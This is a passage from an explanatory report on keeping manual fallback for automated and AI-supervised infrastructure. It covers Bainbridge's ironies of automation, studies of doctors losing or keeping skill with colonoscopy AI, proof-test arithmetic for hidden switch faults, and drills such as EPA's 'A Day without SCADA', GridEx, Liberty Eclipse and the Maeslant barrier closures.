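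The hospital had some warning that its preparations were weak. In 2024 the Auditor General of Manitoba found that Shared Health needed to hold exercises to test its response plan (*Cybersecurity Incident Response Process at Shared Health*).

In October 2026 an attack closed the schools in Jerome, Idaho. Cybernews' *Hackers take control of school cameras, locks, and HVAC* says the attackers controlled the electronic locks and that the closure lasted two days. The superintendent is less definite in Idaho News 6's *Jerome schools closed Monday after weekend cyber attack targets district networks*, where he names door locks, cameras and heating among the systems that keep students safe. That report says hackers gained control of "some" connected systems. The district's written statement doesn't mention doors. Closing was reasonable whether or not the attackers controlled the locks, because a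 school can't easily promise parents that its doors will lock when it isn't sure itself.

In none of these accounts is an AI system blamed. But in *Access control in the age of AI*, the security consultant Gillespie writes that access control is becoming more dependent on AI analytics and cloud services. An inside handle or an outside key would bypass the AI too, like the selector on a pump. Turvaurakoitsijat ry, Finland's association of security contractors, advises owners in its notice *Kyberhyökkäys voi avata oven rikollisille* (2026) to check that their locks still work safely during a network fault. Owners can do this with little effort by unplugging the network cable and then trying the door from both sides.

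### How often codes require tests

Fire codes set test intervals for some of this equipment, and the intervals vary by place and code edition. The smoke control row in the table comes from the City of Henderson, Nevada, which applies the International Fire Code. The other two rows come from American model codes, which are binding only where a state or city has adopted them.

| Equipment | Code | Basic interval |
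|---|---|---|
| Fans and dampers used only for smoke | International Fire Code, as applied in Henderson | Twice a year |
| Smoke control that shares the everyday ventilation | International Fire Code, as applied in Henderson | Once a year |
| Lift recall and firefighters' operation | ASME A17.1, 2013 edition | Once a month |
| Exit doors with panic bars or special locks | NFPA 101, 2009 edition, in the building types it names | Once a year |

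Lift recall sends lifts to a set floor and opens their doors so nobody rides into a fire. A firefighter with a key can then operate a lift from inside.

Equipment used only for smoke control needs more frequent tests than equipment shared with everyday ventilation, because nobody notices that it has failed until there is a fire or a test. When an everyday fan fails, the office gets stuffy within hours. Daily use doesn't reveal every fault in shared equipment, though, since a damper may move freely in normal operation and still jam before it reaches its fire position.

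Henderson can approve less frequent testing. An owner may test half the systems each year, completing the cycle in two years. Once all have passed, testing a fifth each year may be enough, over a five-year cycle. For equipment used only for smoke control, a longer interval requires documented weekly self-tests. A self-test can run a fan and check the airflow, but it doesn't test whether the firefighter at the panel will choose the right switch.

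## Can operators still run the system by hand?

People are more likely to choose the right switch if they have used it recently, and automation takes away most of that practice. In the widely cited *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. Operators then get little routine practice but have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the plant is hardest to run.

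### What automation takes away

Bainbridge, a psychologist, writes that an experienced operator bringing a plant to a new level by hand makes few adjustments, and the plant settles smoothly. A novice overcorrects, and the plant swings back and forth around the target.

Suppose the chlorine dose in the example town has slipped from the intended 1 milligram per litre to 0.7, and any change takes 30 minutes to show at the sampling tap. An experienced operator raises the dose by 0.3 and waits. A novice raises it by 0.1 every ten minutes until the tap reads 1. That takes 50 minutes, and by then the dose is 1.2. If the novice corrects the excess in the same way, the dose falls to 0.8, climbs back to 1.2, and keeps swinging between the two.

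Manual control skills fade without use, so Bainbridge expects an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant to perform like a novice when taking over. This is plausible, but the studies Bainbridge cites compare experts with novices rather than following the same operators over time, so a utility can't use them to estimate how quickly its staff will lose the skill.

Operators also need to know how the process behaves, so that they can work out why the pressure has dropped or respond to a fault that nobody planned for. Bainbridge argues that people acquire this knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, and that they recall it easily only if they use it often. The first operators of an automated plant usually learned on the manual one. If a tenth of them leave each year, only about a third are left after ten years, and their replacements may never have acquired this knowledge.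 *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) calls this problem "never-skilling" in the context of medicine. At Yokkaichi, where an AI has adjusted two valves since 2022, a recently hired operator may never have kept the column steady by hand for a whole shift.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from automation without warning does not get that time. In the town, the tower has to be 68% full to give staff three hours to respond during the morning peak, and 76% full if they need another half-hour to understand what is happening.

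Watching the automation doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 which found that even motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice when they fail. At Maple Plain on 11 July 2026, nobody noticed in time. Requiring operators to keep a log helps less than it seems to, because people can write down numbers without thinking. A log that also asks whether the tower is filling or emptying would probably work better.

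Supervisory AI makes checking harder still. If a utility uses a model because it can weigh more measurements than a person, the operator can't check the model's decisions in real time. Bainbridge made this point about computers in 1983 and concluded that an operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable.

### What happens in experiments

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how people take over when automation suddenly fails. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and the researchers varied how much control it left to them. When the system failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. The researchers thought the most likely reason for the lower awareness was that people had stopped working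 things out for themselves and were only taking in information.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a meta-analysis that three of them published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the team ranked the conditions from least to most automated and checked whether the results rose or fell as automation increased. A correlation of +1 means the results always rose, and −1 means they always fell.

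| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help people until it failed, and then they coped worse than those with less automation. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

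Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the level of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with both recovery and awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports a later experiment with a different control task, in which the correlation was close to zero for recovery, and awareness improved with more automation.

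Recovery suffered most, with a correlation of −0.90, when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do. A useful rule for AI would be to have it flag an overloaded line but leave the choice of remedy to the operator. However, only two experiments contribute to that figure, so the rule is a reasonable design preference, not an established law. Another reason for caution is that 14 of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

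Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied whether more automation makes expert operators worse at handling failures, using a full nuclear control-room simulator. Eight crews tested a pressure-relief system, either by hand or with one of three levels of help from a computerised procedure. More automation didn't make them worse at handling a valve that failed to close, and one measure of their awareness improved.

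Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed while the computerised procedure kept working, and a working procedure may well help operators deal with a broken valve. They add that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were, and that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch when more was automated. The objection about the valve is convincing. The simulator study is decent evidence that automation can help people through a plant fault, but it provides little evidence about losing the automation itself.

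In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted operation. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. This result mostly supports leaving the automation on while it works, because disrupted operation is not the same as failed automation.

Experiments like these usually last hours. They can measure lost awareness, but not technique that fades over years.

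### Doctors who worked with AI

The most direct measurements of what AI does to skill come from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Doctors use colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After introducing the AI, the clinics used it only on some dates, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after its introduction.

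In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who come to rely on help are less motivated and less focused without it.

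There are other possible explanations. After Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried because they were busier. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, notes in the critique *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study didn't report how long they spent looking. The mix of patients had also changed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou thinks some differences probably remained.

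The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt, because doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than before they had any AI. Lost skill could explain this if the AI made up for only half of the loss, but a change in patients or workload would also explain it. The clinics also did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, although these were rare enough that the study could have missed a change.

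Two other studies found no lasting loss. In one of them, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The research team included developers of the AI, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial.

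*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured doctors' performance in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Of the three studies' designs, this one is closest to a manual fallback. Mori had also worked on the Polish study, so the results don't differ simply because they come from opposing groups of researchers.

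| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 53 | 13 |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| How doctors used AI | On some dates, for about three months | In half the rooms, for three years | For one phase, then not at all |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

The Norwegian figures count only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones. They also don't rule out a moderate loss. Detection among the six experienced doctors went from 28.3% to 27.2%, and the confidence interval includes a drop of about five percentage points.

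The Polish result is a warning worth following up, but it doesn't establish that AI erodes skill. In a February 2026 letter, *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group says the studies differ too much in length, population and method for a definite conclusion. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a later review, also calls the evidence inconsistent.

These results are even harder to apply to a waterworks. A doctor with AI still steers the camera, removes the polyps and sees several patients a day, much like an operator whose AI flags odd readings. An operator whose AI sets the pumps and doses gives up much more of the work and may go months without doing it, so they could lose more skill. The doctors also knew beforehand that they would be working without AI, whereas an operator might find out in the middle of a failure.

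### Matching the remedy to the loss

Before a utility trains its staff to run the system by hand, it should decide whether they are likely to lack skill, information or enough people. Practice at the pump won't help someone who doesn't know the water level in the tower, and training won't let one person be at 12 sewage stations at once.

| What is missing | What it looks like in the town | Main remedy | Evidence that it works |
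|---|---|---|---|
| Manual technique | The chlorine dose swings between 0.8 and 1.2 | Scheduled manual running | Mixed, and mostly from medicine |
| Knowledge of the process | Nobody can explain a drop in pressure | Simulator practice | Fair for known faults, weak for new ones |
| Awareness of the present state | Nobody knows whether the tower is filling | A written takeover procedure, and leaving some decisions to people | Some for leaving decisions, little for the procedure |
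| Enough staff | One operator has 12 stations to visit | Minimum staffing | Simple arithmetic and the attacks of July 2026 |

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Some operators may want to do this. Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

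The Japanese doctors did something similar by working in rooms without AI, and they kept their skill. But the Polish doctors also worked without AI on many days, and their detection rate fell. Regular practice therefore seems sensible but may not be enough, and none of these studies shows how often people need it.

A useful simulator can be inexpensive. Bainbridge says a very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions require a realistic copy of the plant. A spreadsheet that models a 30-minute delay would be enough to teach the town's operators not to adjust the dose again before the chlorine reading has had time to respond. For faults that leave a few minutes to respond, operators can rehearse a short routine, such as stopping the dosing pump, until they do it without thinking.

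Studies that Bainbridge cites found that simple pictures of a control panel could train people to recognise some faults, but only those visible in a steady set of readings, and didn't prepare them for faults they had never seen. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies. A trainer could freeze the tower's level reading without telling the operator and see whether the operator goes to check the gauge. A simulator also has to match the plant. EPRI's warning that ordinary simulators can't reproduce newer power grids applies to any utility that has changed its equipment since buying its simulator.

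A one-page written procedure can quickly restore some of an operator's awareness of the system. In the town, the steps might be to read the pressure gauge, check which selectors are in "hand", test the chlorine at the tap and call the last person on shift. The lack of such a page can be deadly, as it may have been in the Washington subway in 2015.

Procedures work less well after the first half-hour. Bainbridge notes that they can't cover every possibility, and finds it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that procedures, training and automation all work only because people vary what they do. This is a good reason to write down the first few checks and leave later decisions to someone who knows the plant.

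Operators also stay more aware if they make some decisions while the automation is running. The meta-analysis supports this, though it draws on few experiments. The town's AI could propose a target for the tower and let the operator set it, which would add some work every night.

Manual operation requires a minimum number of staff. The town's sewage rounds take 24 people a day, and skill can reduce that number only slightly. Plymouth had extra staff to call in during the attacks of July 2026, but Braham had only two public works employees.

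Training enough people to run a system by hand can leave each of them with little practice. If the town's five operators each run the pump by hand for an hour a month, each gets 12 hours of practice a year. The same 60 hours divided among the 34 or so people needed to staff the sewage rounds would give each of them less than two. Borrowed staff could do the simple rounds while the regular operators handle chlorine and fault-finding.

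### When practice causes the failure

Manual practice on a live plant will sometimes go wrong. An operator may overfill the tower or forget to return the selector to "auto". Whether practice is worth that risk depends on how much it improves the fallback.

In the earlier figures, two controllers that share some failures leave the pump without automatic control for 9.5 hours a year. If manual control fails one time in ten, the pump is out of action for about one of those hours. If it fails three times in ten because operators are out of practice, the pump is out for nearly three. Practice would therefore prevent 1.9 hours of downtime a year. If operators practiced for 60 hours a year, total downtime would fall unless their mistakes stopped the pump for more than one hour in every 32 hours of practice.

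An hour lost in practice does less harm than an hour lost in an emergency, because the operator can choose a quiet morning with plenty of water in the tower and a colleague beside the controller. Chlorine dosing is riskier to practise because a mistake may reach customers before anyone can correct it. Operators should learn it on a simulator and practise on the plant only with a pump that can't deliver a dangerous dose.

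Bainbridge expected the most successful automated systems to need the most operator training, because their operators get the least experience from ordinary faults. So although the argument for practice is weakest at a plant where automation rarely fails and mistakes have serious consequences, such a plant has the best case for a good simulator.

### Can AI teach or guide operators?

AI can help people while it is working. In Norway, inexperienced doctors using AI found polyps in 39.5% of patients, compared with 31.9% before. After the researchers removed the AI, the rate was 36.3%. But the improvement over the original rate almost disappeared after allowing for which doctors had done the examinations, so the doctors had learned little that lasted from using the AI.

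Other results are more encouraging. The best Japanese doctors improved in rooms without AI, and Okumura's group thinks they may have carried over skill from the rooms with it. The group also cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), in which trainees who began with AI later performed better colonoscopies. If plant operators learn in a similar way, an AI could help train them by inventing new faults for a simulator or explaining afterwards why a dose was too high. Utilities would need to test this, since it extrapolates from medicine.

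An AI could also guide operators through a fallback, as the computerised procedure did in the nuclear simulator. It would have to run separately from the AI that has just failed, on a computer that still works when the network is down. Bainbridge warned that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves.

Operators can also pick up bad habits from an AI. An operator who watches the town's AI let the tower drop to 38% every evening may treat that level as normal when running the pump by hand, even though people respond too slowly to run it that low safely. A trainer can catch this by having operators choose a tower level in the simulator before they see the AI's choice, then explain the difference.

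## How are manual controls and the people who use them tested?

A well-trained operator still can't start a pump if the switch is broken. In the example town, each sewage pump's selector normally stays in "auto", and a fault there soon stops the pump and sets off an alarm. A fault in the "hand" position can go unnoticed until somebody turns the selector, which may not happen until all the controllers have failed. The contacts may corrode, or an electrician may forget to put back a fuse, and the pump will keep running normally in "auto".

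Standby diesel engines, batteries and rarely used valves can fail in the same way, without anyone noticing. A proof test is meant to find these faults before the equipment is needed.

### How often should staff test a switch?

Suppose a switch develops hidden faults at an average rate of λ a year, and staff test it every *T* years. It works just after a test. The chance that it has failed then rises steadily, to about λ*T* just before the next test. Averaged over the whole interval,

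chance of failure when needed ≈ λ*T* / 2

Suppose each of the town's 12 station selectors develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average, or 0.02 faults a year. With yearly tests, each has a 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1% chance of failing when a crew needs it. The chance that all 12 work is 0.99¹², or 89%.

| Time between tests of each switch | One switch fails when needed | All 12 work | At least 11 work |
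|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.08% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| One year | 1% | 89% | 99% |
| Three years | 3% | 70% | 95% |
| Ten years | 9% | 31% | 69% |

The last column matters if the town owns one portable pump, which a crew could take to a station whose switch had failed. With yearly tests, one pump is nearly always enough.

For a ten-year interval, the short formula gives 10%. The exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / λ*T*, gives 9%, because a switch that has already failed can't fail again. The table also assumes that staff spread the tests of different switches over the interval. If the town installed all 12 selectors on one day and then left them untested, the chance that all 12 worked would average 38% over the ten years and would fall to 9% by the end.

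These figures assume that faults are equally likely in any month and strike each switch independently, that each test finds every fault, and that staff repair faults at once. Real tests often miss some. If a contractor has rewired a selector so that "hand" works through the PLC, a test with the PLC running won't reveal it. Suppose the yearly test finds only four-fifths of the faults and the rest build up for ten years. The average chance of failure is then 0.8% + 2% = 2.8%, nearly three times the original figure. More frequent tests of the same kind would reduce only the 0.8%.

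### Adding human error

The crew must also use a working switch correctly. If a crew makes a serious mistake at one station in 50, the chance of success at each station falls from 99% to about 97%, and the chance of success at all 12 falls from 89% to 70%. On these figures, human error reduces the chance of success at all 12 stations more than a year of hidden faults does.

The failure rate of one in 50 is a guess. CGI (2017), the IT company that built the computer system for two Dutch storm barriers, says people fail on average once in 1,000 times. At that rate the town would have an 88% chance of getting all 12 stations right. But the rate varies by task, and a tired technician at an unfamiliar panel will probably do much worse than someone doing a routine job. Mistakes may also not be independent. If the printed instructions give the wrong selector position, every crew may make the same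 mistake.

Tests can introduce errors too. If a technician leaves a fuse out of the "hand" circuit after one test in 200, each switch has an extra 0.5% chance of failing, however often the town tests it. Monthly tests then reduce the total chance of failure from about 1.5% to 0.6%, rather than to 0.08%. Having a second person check the panel after each test would help more than testing every week.

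### From an inspection to a surprise

Utilities can choose tests ranging from a quick look at a panel to an unannounced loss of automation. More realistic tests find more problems but put the service at greater risk.

| Test | What a success proves | What it misses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The switch, key and instructions are in place | Whether the equipment works | Staff mistake a tidy panel for a working one |
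| Operating one device | That pump starts in "hand" today | Travel, staffing and the other stations | Someone leaves the selector in the wrong position |
| Table-top discussion | People know who decides and whom to call | Broken equipment and real travel times | The group relies on something that doesn't exist |
| One site run by hand | A crew can keep that site going for some hours | Whether there are enough crews for every site | An overflow or a wrong chemical dose |
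| Full live isolation | The whole service runs without its outside connections | Surprise, and faults that take weeks to appear | Customers lose service |
| Unannounced test | The people on shift notice the failure and cope | Damage that only a real attack or storm would cause | Staff call the police, or a real emergency begins |

Table-top discussions are a cheap way to start. CISA's *Situation Manual* (2023) contains a ready-made discussion exercise for water utilities, with two one-hour modules and a 20-minute debrief. In the town, the group might discover that its plan sends the same technician to the water pump and to three sewage stations, but it wouldn't discover that the technician's key no longer fits. Ohrt, in *Cyber-Informed Engineering for Public Works*, describes a plant whose staff asked how they would operate it without automation. They listed the procedures and resources they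 would need, which is useful but doesn't show that they could run the plant manually.

Running one site by hand tests that list, ideally with an ordinary member of staff, because the most experienced operator may be on holiday when the automation fails. FlaWARN's *Back to Basics* (2022), a set of training slides for Florida water utilities, describes a plant where lightning badly damaged the switchgear and SCADA. The newest operator, who was alone on shift, maintained pressure and all the chemical feeds by following written procedures. The slides omit the town's real name, and one success is little evidence of how often this works. Still, it suggests that a good test is to give the newest operator the procedures and see where they get stuck.

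The town could combine equipment tests with practice by running a different sewage station by hand each month. This would test every selector once a year, and five operators taking turns in pairs would each practise nearly five times. To find more of the hidden faults, the crew should first switch off the station's PLC and work without its mobile network connection.

A full live isolation can reveal problems that would not show up in a test of a single site, such as two crews needing the same van, or logins that depend on a password server in the finance office. For this reason, CISA and its partners advise operators to test the isolation of all their vital systems together. The town should start with a full water tower in dry weather and agree beforehand when to stop, for example if the tower falls to 1,700 cubic metres. It also needs a phrase that means "this is a real emergency", so that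 nobody mistakes a burst pipe for part of the test.

Announced tests leave out the time people take to notice a failure, which in the example is 60 of the 180 minutes needed to restart the water pump. Dutch engineers treat the early steps separately for this reason. *Werkwijze bepalen kans op niet sluiten per sluitvraag met scoretabellen* (Casteleijn and van Bree, 2017) sets out a method for estimating the chance that a flood barrier won't close when needed. The method scores the alarm and the mobilisation of staff as separate steps, and a test that begins with staff already at the gate checks neither.

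Only an unannounced test can measure the whole response, but it should come after the other tests, because a utility that hasn't yet run one site by hand would learn little from trying and failing to run them all that way at night. Someone outside the shift has to know about the test and be able to stop it.

### What counts as a pass

Staff may count almost any drill as a success if nobody sets a pass mark in advance. The town can base its pass marks on the harm it wants to avoid.

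| Measure | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time from failure until the water pump runs in "hand" | 3 hours | The planned reserve in the tower covers this |
| Time until a crew has pumped down every sewage station | 2 hours | The stations then overflow |
| Time the staff keep the service going | 24 hours | This includes the night and every change of shift |
| Lowest level in the tower | 500 cubic metres | Firefighters need this much |
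| Chlorine at the sampling tap | 0.9 to 1.1 milligrams per litre after the first two hours | A wider swing suggests that the operator is overcorrecting |
| Return to automatic | Every selector in "auto" and every old target restored | A forgotten selector causes the next failure |

A pass mark is useful partly because it reveals plans that could never have worked. The town would fail the second test even if everyone did their job perfectly, because its four crews need the full two hours for their first round, which leaves no time to notice the failure or call anyone in. The town can fix this with the float switches but not with more practice.

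The 24-hour test is much stricter than the annual requirement for North American control centres, which have to run from their backup for two hours. A two-hour test shows that the backup works, but not that the same people can keep using it through the night. A 24-hour test gives managers real figures for fuel, chlorine and overtime, which they can multiply by 90 to estimate the needs for three months, though it doesn't show whether a town could last that long.

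Observers should also record each time someone uses something that would be unavailable in a real failure. If a crew uses a phone map to find a station during a simulated network outage, the town learns that it needs paper maps.

### What water utilities rehearse

On 8 July 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held a national drill called "A Day without SCADA". EPA (2026) planned it as a two-hour virtual exercise in which utilities lose phone and internet services, have little or no remote access to SCADA, cloud services, email or internet telephones, and face progressively worse conditions. According to EPA, each utility could either practise manual operation at its own system or join a table-top discussion. WaterISAC's *EPA to Conduct 2026 National Cyber Drill* (2026) encouraged utilities to use the drill to check their manual procedures and look for single points of failure.

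The two options test different things, since only staff who spent the two hours at their own pumps, rather than in a discussion, could have found a broken switch. EPA doesn't appear to have published results, so it is unclear how many utilities chose each option or what they found.

The attacks on Minnesota's water systems began 18 days later. The drill was a good rehearsal for Plymouth's site checks, but it was less like what happened in Braham, where somebody had to notice that the well had stopped. Nobody seems to have checked whether the utilities that took part in the drill coped better than those that didn't. This comparison would be inexpensive, and even a rough one would be better evidence than participants' opinions of the drill. It would have to take into account that well-run utilities are probably keener to join.

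The water industry also has an exercise called a "Day without Automation", in which a utility assesses whether it could operate if its digital systems were unavailable or unreliable. Wright calls it one of the simplest methods in the industry's guidance on cyber-informed engineering, and wants EPA to add it to its list of table-top exercises. It is broader than a drill about lost connections because staff also have to ask what they would do if the screens still worked but might be wrong. Despite its name, the exercise can be done on paper, so a utility that has completed it may never have switched equipment to manual control.

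Water utilities have no live exercise for defending real equipment from an attack. Wright proposes creating one at Idaho National Laboratory, which has a test site with about 450 feet of water main and a wastewater lagoon. Researchers have used the site to study contamination, and the laboratory has begun adding a SCADA system. Water staff make up less than 5% of participants in the laboratory's free courses on industrial cybersecurity, and Wright suggests paying for their travel.

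### GridEx, Liberty Eclipse and nuclear plants

GridEx, North America's largest grid security exercise, takes place every two years. Participants respond to a shared scenario of cyber and physical attacks. The American Public Power Association (2025) reports that more than 370 organisations took part on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, and that a table-top exercise followed on the 20th. Much of its value is in showing whether hundreds of organisations can coordinate, which no utility can test alone.

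The number of participants is a poor measure of how hard the test was. SecurityWeek (2025) attributes part of the growth in participation to new, easier ways to take part. PJM (2025), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, let organisations choose a level of participation, such as a simulator or a table-top exercise. It also asked them to prepare one to three "injects", the scripted events that planners feed to players. Planners can therefore choose whether to test their utility's worst weakness or avoid it.

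An earlier GridEx discussion considered manual operation. Participants doubted whether the data links between control centres could survive certain faults that affect the main and backup links together. According to the American Public Power Association, the resulting report urged the industry to look at ways to maintain basic grid operation with "minimal data and manual methods". The recommendation was sensible, but it suggests that the industry didn't yet have a method it trusted. American Public Power Association (2026) reports that a lessons-learned report on the 2025 exercise came out in March 2026, and that improvements are planned for the next exercise in 2027.

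Liberty Eclipse is smaller and much more realistic. *Does practice make perfect?*, a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, points out that few operators would allow a simulated attack on their live systems, so the exercise uses an isolated grid on Plum Island, New York. The Department of Energy's *Liberty Eclipse* says the test grid carries power but is not connected to the national one. NRECA's *Liberty Eclipse Offers Out-of-the-Box Cybersecurity Training for Co-ops* puts its size at about a dozen substations. One participant told NRECA that those taking part live on the grid they work on, so a bad decision affects their own power.

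*DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) describes a five-day exercise with more than 300 people on site. Three utility teams defended live substations against attackers from the national laboratories and partner organisations. The attacks ranged from clumsy and obvious to a stealthy one designed to have physical effects. The stealthy kind is probably the best training for manual fallback, because operators have to decide when to stop trusting equipment that still seems to work.

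Participants in Liberty Eclipse help design the test grid to resemble their own, but they can't bring their own substations. The exercise can therefore show that a team knows how to restore power, but not that the breakers in its own substations will close. The Department of Energy describes the exercise as low-stress and no-fault, and the attackers discuss their methods with the defenders while it runs. This helps participants learn but doesn't produce a pass rate. About 300 people take part each year, a small share of the industry, though the department planned a separate training week in 2026 for public power utilities and cooperatives (American Public Power Association, 2026).

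A cheaper exercise tests only emergency communications, which every manual plan needs, for example to dispatch power stations by phone. The Department of Energy's *Connected Under Pressure* (2026) describes a drill in which the department invited electricity companies to try out their emergency communications throughout September 2026.

Nuclear plants test people and equipment together at least once. US reactors have controls outside the main control room so that operators can shut the plant down if fire or smoke forces them out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on start-up testing calls for a new plant to demonstrate this on the real reactor. A crew no larger than the normal shift shuts it down from outside the control room and holds it stable for at least 30 minutes. After that, plants mostly test individual switches and instruments at set intervals, and operators rehearse the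 procedure. Black-start testing involves the same compromise, with single generators checked much more often than a whole restoration. The start-up test is done without smoke and while the plant is new, so later tests have to detect faults that develop with age.

### The yearly closure of the Maeslant barrier

A computer decides whether to close the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam, and people are the backup. The barrier's two gates float out across the shipping channel, fill with water and sink onto a sill. Together with the nearby Hartel barrier, they protect about two million people. According to *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023), a report by the Dutch government's IT review board, Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, the computer orders a closure when it forecasts a water level in Rotterdam more than 3 metres above the national reference level. Staff can also operate both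 barriers locally. *Een digital twin voor de Maeslantkering* describes the closure itself as automatic too, with operating staff as backup.

CGI says the ministry chose a computer because a human error rate of one in 1,000 would have limited the barrier's reliability too much. That made sense under the earlier limit of one failed closure in 1,000, since human error alone would have used all of it. Under today's legal limit of one in 100, human error would use a tenth. The case for letting a computer decide therefore depends on how reliable both people and the rest of the barrier are.

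Staff test Rotterdam's storm surge barrier every month and close it completely once a year. DutchNews' *Rotterdam’s massive storm surge barrier passes its annual test* (2023) reports that the gates took 30 minutes to close that year and another 90 to sink. The full closure disrupts port traffic. Port of Rotterdam's *Test closure on Nieuwe Waterweg and Hartelkanaal surge barriers* (2026) announced that the closure of 12 September 2026 would block the channel for more than 15 hours, and set a reserve date two weeks later.

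September is a good month for the barrier's full test because the Dutch storm season runs from October to April. If hidden faults build up steadily, their average chance is about 0.3λ during the season, compared with 0.5λ over the whole year. The town could likewise test its sewage stations just before the rainy months. People need testing before the season too. Omroep Archipel's *Waterschap Hollandse Delta klaar voor het stormseizoen* (2026) reports that a water board south of Rotterdam closed its gates as a test and gave its 300 volunteer dike watchers their yearly training in spotting damage and reporting it by radio.

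A planned closure of a storm surge barrier can't reproduce a storm, so a yearly test in calm weather would miss a fault that appears only in high wind. *The coincidence of severe storm tides and weather conditions* (Bakker, 2026) examines how severe storm tides can arrive together with weather that makes a barrier less likely to close.

Yearly closures also cannot prove that the barrier meets its legal limit. To be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in 100 closures, engineers would need 299 closures in a row without a failure. The barrier has stood since 1997, and even 29 perfect yearly tests would show, with the same confidence, only that it fails less than about one time in ten. Engineers therefore have to calculate the overall failure rate from tests of the parts, and use the full closure to look for problems that the calculation left out. The town has the same problem, because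 it could never run enough full isolations to measure how often they fail.

Calculations and simulated tests are reliable only if they match the real system closely. The IT review board found that the automated test environment, the actual software and the engineers' reconstruction of what the software does all differed, so new software could have passed its tests and still behaved differently at the barrier. The board also reported that none of about 2,100 incidents at the two barriers over 12 years came from errors in the existing software. This is a strong record for fixed, well-tested programs, though the board could see only a small part of the log files. The board advised keeping the software and replacing the hardware.

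Testing has also shown that the barriers need work. EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* quotes a senior government adviser as saying that two of the country's six storm barriers, which it does not name, were found in 2025 not to meet the legal requirements. Rijkswaterstaat's *Marktconsultatie inzake project Vervangen Bediening- en Besturingssysteem Maeslantkering* (2025) says the agency plans to replace the Maeslant barrier's main control system before 2030, when the system will reach the end of its life and no longer meet the reliability requirements.

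Dutch law sets a maximum probability that a storm barrier will fail to close, but no maximum for failing to reopen. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) recommends also assessing the probability of failing to reopen where it matters, for example where river water has to flow out. A utility's drills can have the same gap if they end once the pumps are running in "hand" and nobody tests the return to "auto".

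### What a test for supervisory AI would add

The public descriptions of EPA's drill, GridEx and Liberty Eclipse don't mention switching off a supervisory AI. The tests below are therefore inferred from how such systems work, and no utility's results show how well the tests perform.

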